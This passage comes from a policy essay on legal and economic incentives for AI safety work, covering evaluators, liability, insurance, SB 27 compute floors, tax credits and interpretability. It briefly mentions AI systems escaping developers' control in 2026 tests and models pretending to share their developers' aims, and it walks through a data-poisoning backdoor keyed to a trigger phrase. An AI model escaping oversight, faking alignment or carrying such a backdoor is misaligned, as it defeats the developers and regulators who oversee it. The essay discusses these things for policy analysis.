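Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. An embedded evaluator may see plans for unreleased products, training methods that rivals would pay for, and security weaknesses that attackers could use. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a careless METR employee could pass one company's secrets to the other. Separate teams, confidentiality duties and the security rules that apply to the developers' own employees would reduce the risk. Both companies have accepted embedded evaluators voluntarily, so they evidently consider the risk manageable, though they may feel differently if the state selects the evaluators.

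The shortage of evaluators is harder to overcome. Six developers with six evaluators each would need 36 people, as many as the European AI Office had in its evaluation unit shortly before enforcement began. A legal requirement would create steady demand and encourage more people to train for the work, but the first recruits would probably come from developers' own safety teams. If ten researchers leave a developer and return as its evaluators, oversight becomes more independent, but the total amount of safety work doesn't increase until the developer replaces them. Evaluators may also hope to be hired by the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient even if they are assigned at random. A waiting period before they could take such jobs would help, but it would make evaluation a less attractive career.

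California could begin with the few largest developers and expand as the profession grows. It could also set rules for what counts as an adequate evaluation, as more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged in a letter that Johnson describes. Without such rules, a shortage of evaluators encourages developers and the state to accept whoever is available.

Even excellent evaluators can enforce only the standards they are given. Gallagher argues an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with the framework it wrote for SB 53, because Anthropic made the framework easy to satisfy. Gallagher would prefer something like American accounting, in which an expert nonprofit writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, thinks technologists should lead instead.

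Hadfield, one of Newsom's advisers, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a compromise. The government would decide what results it wants, and private bodies that it licenses and supervises would compete to devise ways of achieving them. This would draw on technical expertise without letting developers write their own rules. But if developers could choose among the private bodies, the most lenient one might attract the most business, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat when factories chose their own.

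## Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, so no official has to decide in advance which tests are good enough. Liability raises *s*, the share of the harm that falls on the developer. If *s* reached 1, a profit-seeking developer would run every test that saves society more than it costs. How close *s* gets to 1 depends on the rule courts apply, how much money the developer has and what victims can prove.

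### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. American judges often use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule of thumb that a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was.

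Suppose an untested model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, which is an expected harm of $10 million. The developer can choose from four tests, two of which are standard. Courts know about the standard tests because other developers run them.

| Test | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Run under negligence? | Run under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hacking test | $1 million | $4 million | Yes | Yes |
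| Standard biology test | $1 million | $2 million | Yes | Yes |
| New test that the developer invented | $2 million | $3 million | No | Yes |
| Repeat of all three by another team | $3 million | $0.5 million | No | No |

Under negligence, the developer stops after the standard tests, because no court would hold it liable for skipping a test that nobody else knows about. Under strict liability, it also runs the new test, because it would otherwise have to pay the $3 million. Strict liability therefore gives developers a reason to invent better tests, while negligence mostly gives them a reason to keep up with their rivals. Strict liability also makes a developer consider the risk of each extra model it releases, whereas under negligence a careful developer pays nothing, however many it releases.

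Courts applying negligence law don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as adequate. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, although few tugs had them. But a judge can understand a radio more easily than an evaluation of an AI model's hacking ability. Published safety frameworks may help, because a jury can compare what a developer did with what it and its rivals promised.

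In practice, strict liability and negligence are closer than the table suggests. American product liability is nominally strict, but when the fault is in a product's design, many courts ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence test. Courts also haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company.

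### Harm that a developer cannot pay for or nobody can trace

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and an accident would cause $200 billion of damage, so victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses. A $3 million test would lower the chance of the accident from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. The test would prevent $20 million of damage on average but save the developer only $2 million in liability, so under strict liability the developer wouldn't run it.

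In this example, negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive to test, provided that courts would expect the test. A developer that skips it has a 10 in 10,000 chance of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $20 million, while one that runs it owes nothing, so spending $3 million on the test is worthwhile. The incentive disappears if the developer has less than $3 billion in assets, or if the court makes it pay only for accidents that the test would have prevented, because the expected loss from skipping the test is then $2 million again.

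Problems of proof weaken both rules. An attacker might get help from several chatbots, a textbook and a search engine, and the victims would have to show which of them mattered. If they could do so in only one case in ten, the $20 million expected loss under negligence would fall to $2 million and the $2 million saving under strict liability would fall to $0.2 million, so the test would cost the developer more than it saved under either rule.

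The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident shows that a developer was running the risk of a much larger one, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay while it still had the money. However, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

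### When the developer is too optimistic

Even a rich developer whose responsibility is easy to prove will take too many risks if it underestimates them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In their model, a developer has a finished AI system that may harm people who don't use it. In the first period it can release the system to everyone or run a trial with a limited number of users (beta testing). A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it also does more harm. In the second period the developer decides whether to release the system fully or withdraw it.

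One remedy is to charge the developer for whatever damage occurs, as strict liability does. This charge leads the developer to make the right choice in both periods if the developer and society agree about the risks, but in neither period if the developer is more optimistic than society.

Suppose that fully releasing a system would bring in $100 million. Society estimates a 1% chance that the release would cause $20 billion in damage, an expected loss of $200 million. The developer estimates only a 0.25% chance, an expected loss of $50 million. Even knowing that it would have to pay for all the damage, the developer releases the system because it expects a net gain of $50 million.

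In the trial period, the best number of users, up to a maximum of *κ*, is

*κ* × (*α*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

Here *N* is the number of potential users, *κ* is the smallest trial that is certain to reveal the harm, and *α* describes how the chance of learning something grows with the size of the trial. Λ is the ratio of the expected later gain from knowing the result, per potential user, to the expected net harm from adding one person to the trial. Suppose *N* is 100 million, *κ* is 1 million and *α* is ½. If Λ is 0.010 according to society's beliefs, the best trial has 250,000 users. An optimistic developer expects less harm during the trial and a better chance of success after it, so its Λ might be 0.014. It would want 490,000 users, almost twice as many. An even more optimistic developer would skip the trial and release the system to everyone.

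The regulator could instead charge developers in advance for the harm it expects. But to get the size of the trial right, it would have to adjust the charge to each developer's beliefs, and developers would exaggerate their worry to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator control the release itself. If the risk looks small enough, it allows full release at once. Otherwise it caps the trial, at 250,000 users in their example, and then approves the system or orders its withdrawal based on the results. In their model, this produces the best outcome without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes, and it still works when the developer can't pay for all the damage.

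The result depends on the assumption that society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, are correct. An overly fearful regulator would keep useful systems off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than officials and the two sides broadly agree about the risks. Some developers also limit releases voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. A cap on users would have done little about the escapes of 2026, which happened during the developers' own tests.

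This model's main limitation for studying investment in safety is that the developer has already designed its system and can only decide who gets it. In the 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the developer also chose how novel the system would be. Regulatory approval alone was not enough in that version, because developers still had an incentive to build systems that were too risky. The paper recommended combining required trials with liability, which came close to the best outcome even when developers could not pay for all the damage. Liability may therefore still be useful for influencing what developers build, even though approval can stop a dangerous release.

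### When insurers improve safety

Insurance can make up for a developer's lack of assets, because the insurer's money is available to victims too. But it also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company takes less care when someone else will pay. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

For insurance to encourage safety work, the insurer has to be able to see and judge that work. If the law made the developer carry $50 billion of insurance, the $3 million test would lower the insurer's expected payout by $5 million. The insurer could then offer a discount of, say, $4 million, and the developer would run the test. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, testing would save the developer nothing on the insured part of the damage.

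Trout finds more room for improvement with catastrophes that hurt outsiders than with ordinary product faults and small accidents, because customers already punish the latter. Developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, may hope for a government rescue, or may be overconfident and racing for market share. Insurers can counter this by leaving part of each loss with the developer, pricing each developer's risk separately, inspecting its work, and refusing cover to companies that ignore a safety code. Some also pay for safety research. Their record is mixed. Critics cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information.

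Trout, who works for an AI insurer, proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally they would all buy the cover from one specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A single insurer could not lose business to a more lenient one, and it would keep the benefit of any research it paid for. Developers that owned it jointly would want to police one another, because one company's accident would cost them all money. The mandate would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company.

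American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Each plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that covers, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Insurers would find AI risk harder to price, because developers replace their models every few months while reactors change slowly, and because there is no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on.

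The cover available for AI is also far too small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. With that much cover, the $3 million test would save the insurer only $30,000. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies. A government that required $50 billion of cover would probably have to guarantee much of it, which would revive the hope of a rescue. A mutual run by today's leading developers might also set terms that newcomers could not meet.

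An insurance mandate could still be worthwhile if the insurer acted mainly as an inspector with a financial stake in finding problems. The insurer would then have a stronger reason to be strict than an auditor paid by the developer. The mandate would do little for bias testing, where losses are smaller.

### The incentive not to look

In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages after a Pinto caught fire in a rear-end collision. The judge cut the sum to $3.5 million. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had revealed the weakness of the fuel system before the company sold the car.

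A developer's lawyers may respond to such cases by advising it not to test. Suppose a test costs $1 million and saves the developer $3 million in expected damages by catching faults. If the written results also raise its chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit by two percentage points, they add $4 million to its expected costs. The developer is then better off not testing, although it would run the test if the results could never be used in court.

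AI developers often can't completely remove a fault they find, whereas many carmakers can. A developer that learns its safeguards fail in 1% of attacks may have to choose between cancelling the release and selling a model with a documented weakness.

This fear affects what companies write down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to computer break-ins. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report, or to leave out recommendations, in case the report came out in court. Lawyers also kept findings from insurers, which makes it harder for insurers to learn which precautions work. The study covered investigations after an incident, so it doesn't show how many companies avoid testing.

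The choice of liability rule can reduce the problem. Under a negligence rule, failing to run an obvious test is evidence of carelessness, but a developer may still avoid an unusual test that no court would expect. Under strict liability, a developer owes victims the same compensation whether or not it knew about the fault, so its knowledge matters mainly for punitive damages.

### Safe harbours and protected self-audits

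Another answer is to protect companies that look for their own faults. Since 1995, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly (now within 21 days) and corrects it. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm.

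In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared these cases with ordinary enforcement. Self-reported violations were typically minor, and they concerned paperwork more often than the violations the agency found. Toffel and Short were more positive in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), finding that facilities that reported their own violations went on to improve both their compliance and environmental performance. Both findings can be true, because a company that takes its duties seriously may start by reporting small faults. But the facilities chose whether to report, so the improvement may reflect the kind of company that volunteers.

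American lending law is a useful precedent for bias testing. A lender that tests itself for discrimination, for example by sending in people who pose as borrowers, can keep the results out of court if it corrects any likely violations. The protection doesn't cover analysis of existing loan files. A similar rule for hiring software could protect experiments that change only the name on an application, while still allowing the impact ratios for real applicants to be used in court.

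Texas has applied the idea to AI in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The act gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing, or if it substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework. The defence covers only breaches of the act, which mostly bans deliberate misuse, so it probably has little effect on safety testing by frontier developers.

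A broader safe harbour can weaken the incentive to test. An early version of California's SB 813 offered developers civil immunity for harm from a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). In the example of the four tests, if the certifier required only the two standard ones, immunity would remove the developer's reason to run the new test, even if developers without a certificate faced strict liability. Testing would fall to the level expected under negligence, and courts could no longer raise that level.

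A narrower protection would avoid most of this. The developer would still owe victims full compensation, but it would not face punitive damages for a fault it had found through testing, reported to the regulator and made a serious effort to fix. It would still have a financial reason to run the new test, with much less reason to fear the results.

### What product liability has done to research

Nobody has measured how liability affects safety research at AI developers, but economists have studied its effect on research in other industries. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore examined American manufacturers and estimated that, at the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. Liability reduced research at very high levels of liability costs.

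Galasso and Luo, in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), studied American states that limited what patients could recover from doctors and hospitals. Medical device patents fell by roughly 15% on average, and fell most in the fields of medicine where patients sue most often. A likely reason is that doctors who are less likely to be sued have less reason to buy devices that make treatment safer.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the same economists found the opposite effect after lawsuits over faulty jaw implants. The manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents for implants fell by 36% relative to those for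 other medical devices, while suppliers' own patenting of such materials didn't change significantly.

The implant case suggests a similar risk for general-purpose models. A developer that earns a few thousand dollars from a small medical company, but could face a $100 million lawsuit over that company's product, may refuse to serve medical companies. The companies that adapt its model would then do less research, and the developer would not test more. Developers are less likely to withdraw when the risky use brings in a large share of their revenue, because withdrawing would be expensive.

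Patents are also a poor measure of safety work, since they cover all kinds of inventions. A third study, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), measures safety work more directly. In late 2009, news reports revealed that hospital scanners had given some patients far too much radiation. Galasso and Luo found that companies then developed more technology for controlling the dose. Publicity and worried customers explain this at least as well as lawsuits do, but the finding shows that a sudden rise in a product's perceived risk can direct research towards making it safer.

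### Liability bills at the end of 2026

White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that one of the California bills Attorney General Bonta backed on 7 December concerns developer liability. Bonta had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier. The legislature begins its main work on 4 January 2027.

Lawmakers have also proposed criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). If these penalties applied to individual executives, they could deter even a company that could not pay for a catastrophe, because an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to an insurer. They could also greatly strengthen the incentive not to look for problems, because staff who risked prosecution would have less reason to search for an escape or report one.

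Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

Of two bills in the United States Congress, one would expand AI developers' liability and the other would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers publish information about how their models work and where they fail. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

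The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, or the company withholds evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective. A developer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but failing to test for it is not a defence. The directive should therefore make claims easier to prove and reduce the incentive to avoid tests. It does not help victims when the developer cannot pay, and it covers only claims by individuals, so a company in the position of Hugging Face could not use it.

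## Required safety spending, subsidies and rewards

A developer that faces lawsuits still decides how much to spend on safety, but a spending floor sets a minimum amount or share. Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In December 2026, a California bill proposed giving the state the power to set a floor.

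### What SB 27 would require

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the fullest analysis so far in *Analyzing SB 27*. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and advised one of the bill's sponsors.

The main limits apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Several of the most important numbers are still blank.

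| Provision | Start | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of compute used for frontier research and development | 1 April 2027 | Blank |
| Waiting period before a developer can use a new model for its own AI research | 1 April 2027 | Blank |
| State power to set a minimum amount of compute for safety | July 2027 | Left to the state |
| Independent checks of the developers' reports | 1 October 2028 | Not applicable |
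| Fines, per violation per day | Not applicable | $1 million or a share of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; the share is blank |

The spring start is ambitious, because a California law can take effect that quickly only if two-thirds of each house votes for it.

The bill leaves it to the Office of Emergency Services to decide whether to set a safety floor, but the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, according to White. The reports would also cover their models' abilities and staff surveys on how much AI speeds up the work.

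The floor would apply to compute, so spending on salaries would not count towards it. A developer could meet it most easily with work that uses many chips and few people, such as automated testing.

### How a developer could meet a floor without doing more

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for research and development, 6 of them for safety, and the state requires a safety share of at least 10%. Another 4 of the 100 units go to training its models to stop inventing facts, which the developer has always counted as product development. If it reclassifies those 4 units as safety work, its reported share rises from 6% to 10% and it complies with the law without investing anything more.

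A developer can reasonably relabel work that makes a model invent fewer facts as safety work, because invented facts can hurt people. Much safety work also improves the product, so the developer can defend either label and will choose the one that suits the rule.

Companies do relabel other expenses as research to meet spending thresholds. China offers a lower rate of corporate tax to companies whose research spending exceeds a set share of their sales. Using tax records, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that reported research spending rose significantly in response, but they estimated that about 24% of it was relabelled expenses. The scheme still produced some real research.

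A developer could also add the missing 4 units of compute by rerunning the same automated tests every night. This would count as additional investment, but the developer would learn almost nothing from it.

The level of the required minimum matters as much as the definition. A 5% minimum would not require a developer that already spends 6% to spend more, and might give its managers an argument for cutting back to 5%.

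### Measurement problems in the bill

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 but list several weaknesses. The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. In the example above, the chosen method might rate the chips used for safety work at twice as many operations per hour as the other chips. The developer's 6 units would then count as 12 out of 106, or 11%, and it would meet the floor without changing or relabelling anything.

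The cap and the waiting period do not cover models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer, and a developer could do much of its research with these. Algorithms improve so quickly that a new model below the threshold may outperform an older, larger one. This exemption could also weaken a safety floor if the state calculated the floor only on work with covered models. A developer that moved 40 of its 100 units to smaller models would then owe 10% of the remaining 60, or 6 units, which it already spends. Start-ups could also do research with a large developer's models, without a waiting period and outside the developer's cap, and the developer might then obtain the results.

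Independent checks would begin 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit the reports until then. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that a company can evade nearly any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so an auditor has to account for all the company's compute, not just the part it reports as research.

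Better definitions would make relabelling harder. Dean and Larsen propose that any work that improves capabilities should count as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They also want each report to describe perhaps 30 projects outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. In the example, about 12 of the 30 sampled safety projects would be relabelled product work. If relabelled work made up only a tenth of a developer's reported safety compute, the sample would still include at least one such project 96% of the time, although a reader would have to recognise it from the description.

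Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research go uncounted. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything a developer does, partly because it would leave no exempt category for safety work. A strict definition has the same drawback to a lesser degree. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, for example, a developer would get no credit for reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it also makes models more useful.

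### The cap may matter more than the floor

Once a developer has reached its cap on capability research, extra safety work takes chips only from customers or idle capacity, not from that research. The cap therefore reduces what the developer gives up to do safety work, even without a floor on that work. It also makes relabelling more tempting, since every unit of capability research that passes as safety work helps the developer meet both the cap and the floor.

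Most of the compute that a cap frees may go to customers. In Dean and Larsen's example of a cap, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. The share for customers rises by 32 percentage points, while other research, including safety research, rises by only 7, from 4% to 11%. Software that screens for misuse gains another 7 percentage points. The example is not a forecast, but it shows why a legislature that wants more safety research might combine a cap with a floor.

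A floor without a cap has the opposite limitation. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal model of AI development, a safety floor on its own takes compute from customers and leaves capability research at full speed. Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from research, by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. With the baseline numbers, taking it from customers is better, because slower research also delays improvements to the service. Taking it from research becomes better once research uses more than about 64% of all compute, because a given cut then causes less delay. One leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which favours slowing research.

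Gan also finds that committing in advance to a constant safety share does almost as well as choosing a rule after learning how well safety research works. This gives some support to setting a simple percentage in law. The exception is safety work that also advances capabilities, which is the hardest kind to classify.

Supporters of SB 27 mostly defend it as a way to gain time. Lifland and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by about a year if things go very well. They think governments could use that year to agree on stronger measures while researchers worked on safety. But they worry that even this may come too late, because they forecast that superhuman AI researchers will arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because he thinks time is short, but says he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively.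 An OpenAI employee he quotes likes other parts of the bill but has doubts about caps set as a fraction of compute.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, argued that developers neglect basic safety practices because none is willing to fall behind. A limit on all developers would address that directly. It is less certain to produce useful safety research, because a developer with spare chips still needs people with good ideas about how to use them. Even without a required minimum, the monthly reports would help researchers measure the effect of later laws.

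### Tax credits and other rewards

A government can also pay for part of the work. In the opening example, a developer skipped a $2 million test because it expected to gain only $1 million from it. A subsidy of slightly more than half the cost would change that decision. In Tsoy's economic model, a high enough floor makes developers leave the market, a danger that subsidies avoid.

Arbel, a law professor, calls this approach catalytic regulation and makes four proposals. He argues that rewards are more realistic in Washington than mandates, and that they can produce the safety methods that later mandates would require. The political argument is already dated, because he wrote in April 2026, before that year's break-ins and before the midterm elections made strong federal rules more likely. His argument about safety methods still holds, because a law cannot require tests that have not been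 developed.

Arbel first proposes a tax credit for safety research. He thinks it would influence which team gets the next engineers or chips, even at large developers with plenty of money. He cites OpenAI, which promised 20% of its compute to a safety team that, by his account, received 1% to 2%. He models the credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which supported research on rare diseases and preceded the approval of hundreds of drugs. But that act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales for each drug, so its tax credit was only partly responsible for those approvals.

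The design of a tax credit determines how much additional safety research the public gets for its money. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety research, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $110 million. If the credit covers all safety research, the government pays $22 million for $10 million of additional work. If it covers only the increase, the government pays $2 million. Under either version, a developer could collect $2 million by relabelling $10 million of product work as safety research, without doing any more safety research.

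Arbel proposes audits to prevent this. He also argues that developers would gain too little from diverting safety subsidies to capability research to justify elaborate schemes. But companies can relabel spending by simply changing an entry in their accounts, without diverting any money. The Chinese evidence suggests that ordinary companies will do this when the tax saving is large enough.

Arbel's second proposal is a tax credit for businesses that buy certified AI services, perhaps 10% of what they spend. This would put pressure on foreign developers too, as American incentives for efficient appliances did on manufacturers in Asia. But the cost would grow with sales rather than with the amount of safety work. If customers spent $1 billion on a certified model, the credit would cost the government $100 million, while thorough evaluation costs millions. Certification is a harder problem. A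 meter can measure a refrigerator's efficiency, but no accepted test can show that a model is not merely pretending to share its developer's aims, one of the properties Arbel wants to certify.

The third proposal would give developers with a good safety record priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. This would cost the public little, and a large contract can matter even to a leading developer. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as evidence of this. But the dispute was over limits Anthropic had placed on military uses of its models, so it also shows that a government may use its purchasing power to oppose a developer's safeguards.

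Arbel would also let developers patent safety techniques, provided they licensed the patents to everyone at a modest price. This would address the copying problem, because an inventor would earn something when rivals used its method. Patents on training methods would be difficult to enforce, since a developer usually cannot see how its rivals train their models.

Arbel's fourth proposal is prestige, through a presidential medal and a public ranking. He points to an American quality award whose benefits one analysis estimated at about 820 times its costs, and to a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below average. The programme admits only workplaces that already have good records, so the lower injury rates are weak evidence of its effect. Arbel believes that developers could not easily game prestige, but he also observes that safety benchmarks often track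 a model's general ability. A ranking based on such benchmarks could put the most capable model first even if it is not the safest.

Of the four, the tax credit on increases in spending and the purchasing preference seem most likely to add investment at a reasonable price. Both need a definition of safety work that can withstand pressure from companies with money at stake.

### Grants, public computing power and prizes

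Grants to universities and nonprofits avoid much of the relabelling problem, because the recipients have no large product budget to reclassify and the funder approves each project in advance. The copying problem, which Trout expects to be worst for exploratory research, is also a standard reason for public grants. Free access to publicly owned chips would help the same researchers run experiments they could not otherwise afford. Neither measure makes developers spend more, and a developer might cut its own exploratory work if it expected to use publicly funded results. Gan mentions a tax on AI chips as one possible source of money, an idea the economist Charles Jones has raised as a question.

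Prizes pay only for success, so a company gains nothing by relabelling its existing spending as safety research. But the prize must be large enough to compensate for the risk of failure. If a research project costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of winning, the prize must exceed $25 million to make the project worthwhile for the money alone. The organiser must also define success precisely in advance, so prizes suit problems such as detecting a backdoor that the organiser has hidden in a model, but not open-ended research into unknown dangers.

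### Rewards and requirements in children's medicine

The United States has used both a reward and a requirement to get drug companies to do safety testing in children. Doctors had long given children medicines that companies had tested only on adults. In 1997 Congress offered companies an extra six months without generic competition if they did the studies in children that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested. In 2003 it passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act, which required studies in children for many new drugs and new uses of existing drugs. Both rules remain in force.

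The US Government Accountability Office (2007) found in *Pediatric Drug Research* that from 2002 to 2005 companies agreed to 173 of 214 requests to study patented drugs in children in return for extra months of exclusivity. About 87% of the drugs that earned the extra months got new labelling, often because the studies had revealed a wrong dose, a lack of effect or an unknown side effect. The reward failed for older drugs, which had no exclusivity left to extend. Companies accepted only one of 16 requests for these, and the government had funded studies of seven of the others by the end of 2005.

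The public paid far more than the studies cost. *Labeling Changes and Costs for Clinical Trials Performed Under the US Food and Drug Administration Pediatric Exclusivity Extension* (Sinha, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2018) examined 54 drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012. The studies cost a median of $36.4 million per drug. For the 48 drugs with financial data, the company's median net gain was $176 million. The value of six extra months of exclusivity depends on a drug's sales, mostly to adults, so the largest rewards went to the best-selling drugs rather than those children needed most.

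The requirement cost the public less and reached drugs for which the reward was too small. The Government Accountability Office counted at least 130 products that companies had studied in children since the two laws were renewed in 2007, 80 under the requirement and 50 under the reward (*Pediatric Research*, 2011). But when the FDA let companies finish required studies after approval, they were often late. Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues followed 222 such studies of drugs approved between 2007 and 2014 and found that companies had completed only 34% by December 2017 (*Completion Rate and Reporting of Mandatory Pediatric Postmarketing Studies Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, 2019). Companies had little to fear from finishing late because the FDA was unlikely to withdraw a useful adult medicine over a missing study in children.

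Two features of the reward would be worth copying for AI. The FDA specified the studies in advance, so a company could not earn the extra months by renaming research it had already done. The company also earned them for completing the studies properly, even if the drug did not work in children. If AI developers could earn a reward regardless of their test results, they would have less reason to avoid looking for faults.

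The six months have no close equivalent in AI, because AI models do not have legal monopolies and rivals overtake them within months. Faster approval is the nearest substitute, but developers in the United States do not currently need approval to release a model. SB 27's waiting period would let California offer a shorter wait to developers that completed additional outside tests. But the state could hardly let a developer use a model sooner after the tests had found it dangerous, and a reward that depended on good results would again give developers a reason not to look for problems. A fixed payment for completing the tests would avoid both difficulties, and the state could base it on the cost of the tests instead of the developer's sales.

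## Legal incentives for interpretability research

Interpretability research is the hardest kind of safety work to require or reward. A government can pay a company to complete a test only if it can describe the test in advance, and nobody can yet do that for much of interpretability research. Laws have long required lenders and some other companies to explain their decisions, but for the most part these laws don't give developers a reason to study the inside of their models.

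### Explaining a decision and examining a model

A law can require a company to give people the reasons for decisions that affect them. It can also require the company to show, with evidence from a model's internal computation, that the model is safe. A company may be able to give those reasons without having any such evidence.

Suppose a bank uses a complex model to score loan applicants and rejects anyone who scores below 600. One applicant scores 570, and American law requires the bank to tell her the main reasons for the rejection. To find them, an employee reruns the model several times, each time replacing one entry in her application with a figure typical of successful applicants.

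| Entry changed | Her figure | Replacement | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45% | 30% | 605 |
| Length of credit history | 2 years | 8 years | 588 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 1 | 0 | 582 |
| Savings | $2,000 | $5,000 | 573 |

A bank that uses a model to reject a loan application might tell the applicant that her debts are too high, her credit history is too short and she missed a payment. This explanation is accurate, and it helps her because reducing her debts would probably get her the loan, but the bank didn't have to examine how the model works to give it.

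Now suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the model approves any application containing a particular odd phrase. Her application did not contain the phrase, so her letter would be the same. The bank could send 10,000 accurate letters without discovering the fault. To find it, someone would have to guess the phrase or notice traces of it in the training data or the model's computation.

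### What explanation duties have produced

American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and for decades most of them used scoring formulas that a person could read. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about a phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but that sending the customer a mathematical formula would not.

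The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but these may be just as easy to satisfy. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the people overseeing such a system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, yet the Act sets no standard for how accurate the interpretation must be. A supplier could comply by providing a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the input that seem to have mattered most. Seth and Sankarapu expect later laws to copy whatever evidence regulators accept now.

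Legal duties to explain decisions have prompted some research. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) in response to the GDPR. They proposed telling people the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, which requires no knowledge of how the model works.

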